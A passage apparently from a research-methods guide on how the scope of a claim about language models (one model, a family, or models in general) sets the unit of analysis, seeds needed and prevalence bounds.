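| "In these eight models" | Items and prompts in every model | A result for each model, corrected for the number of tests, and an average that describes only these eight |
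| "In this family" | Training runs | One value per run, after averaging over layers and probe seeds |
| "In language models" | Model families | One value per family, with a lower bound on prevalence |

If the conclusion is about a single model, results from other models don't narrow the interval around that model's score. If it is about a fixed set of models, the researcher should publish every model's score, because readers can't identify an outlier from an average.

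If a claim about a model family covers only the models that a developer has released, the researcher may be able to test all of them, and the only uncertainty then comes from items and prompts. If the claim also covers other models that the same training recipe would produce, she needs models trained from several seeds. Testing models of different sizes is only a partial substitute.

To make a claim about models in general, she first has to define the population, for example open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters released since 2024. She should then include as many developers as possible and treat each model family as one subject. If five independent families all show the effect, the one-sided p-value is 0.031 and the lower bound on prevalence is about 55%. Raising that bound to 90% would take 29 independent families that all show the effect, and the audit by Wu and colleagues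 covered five families. If she believes the effect is universal, she can publish that as a prediction and specify what result in the next model would count against it.
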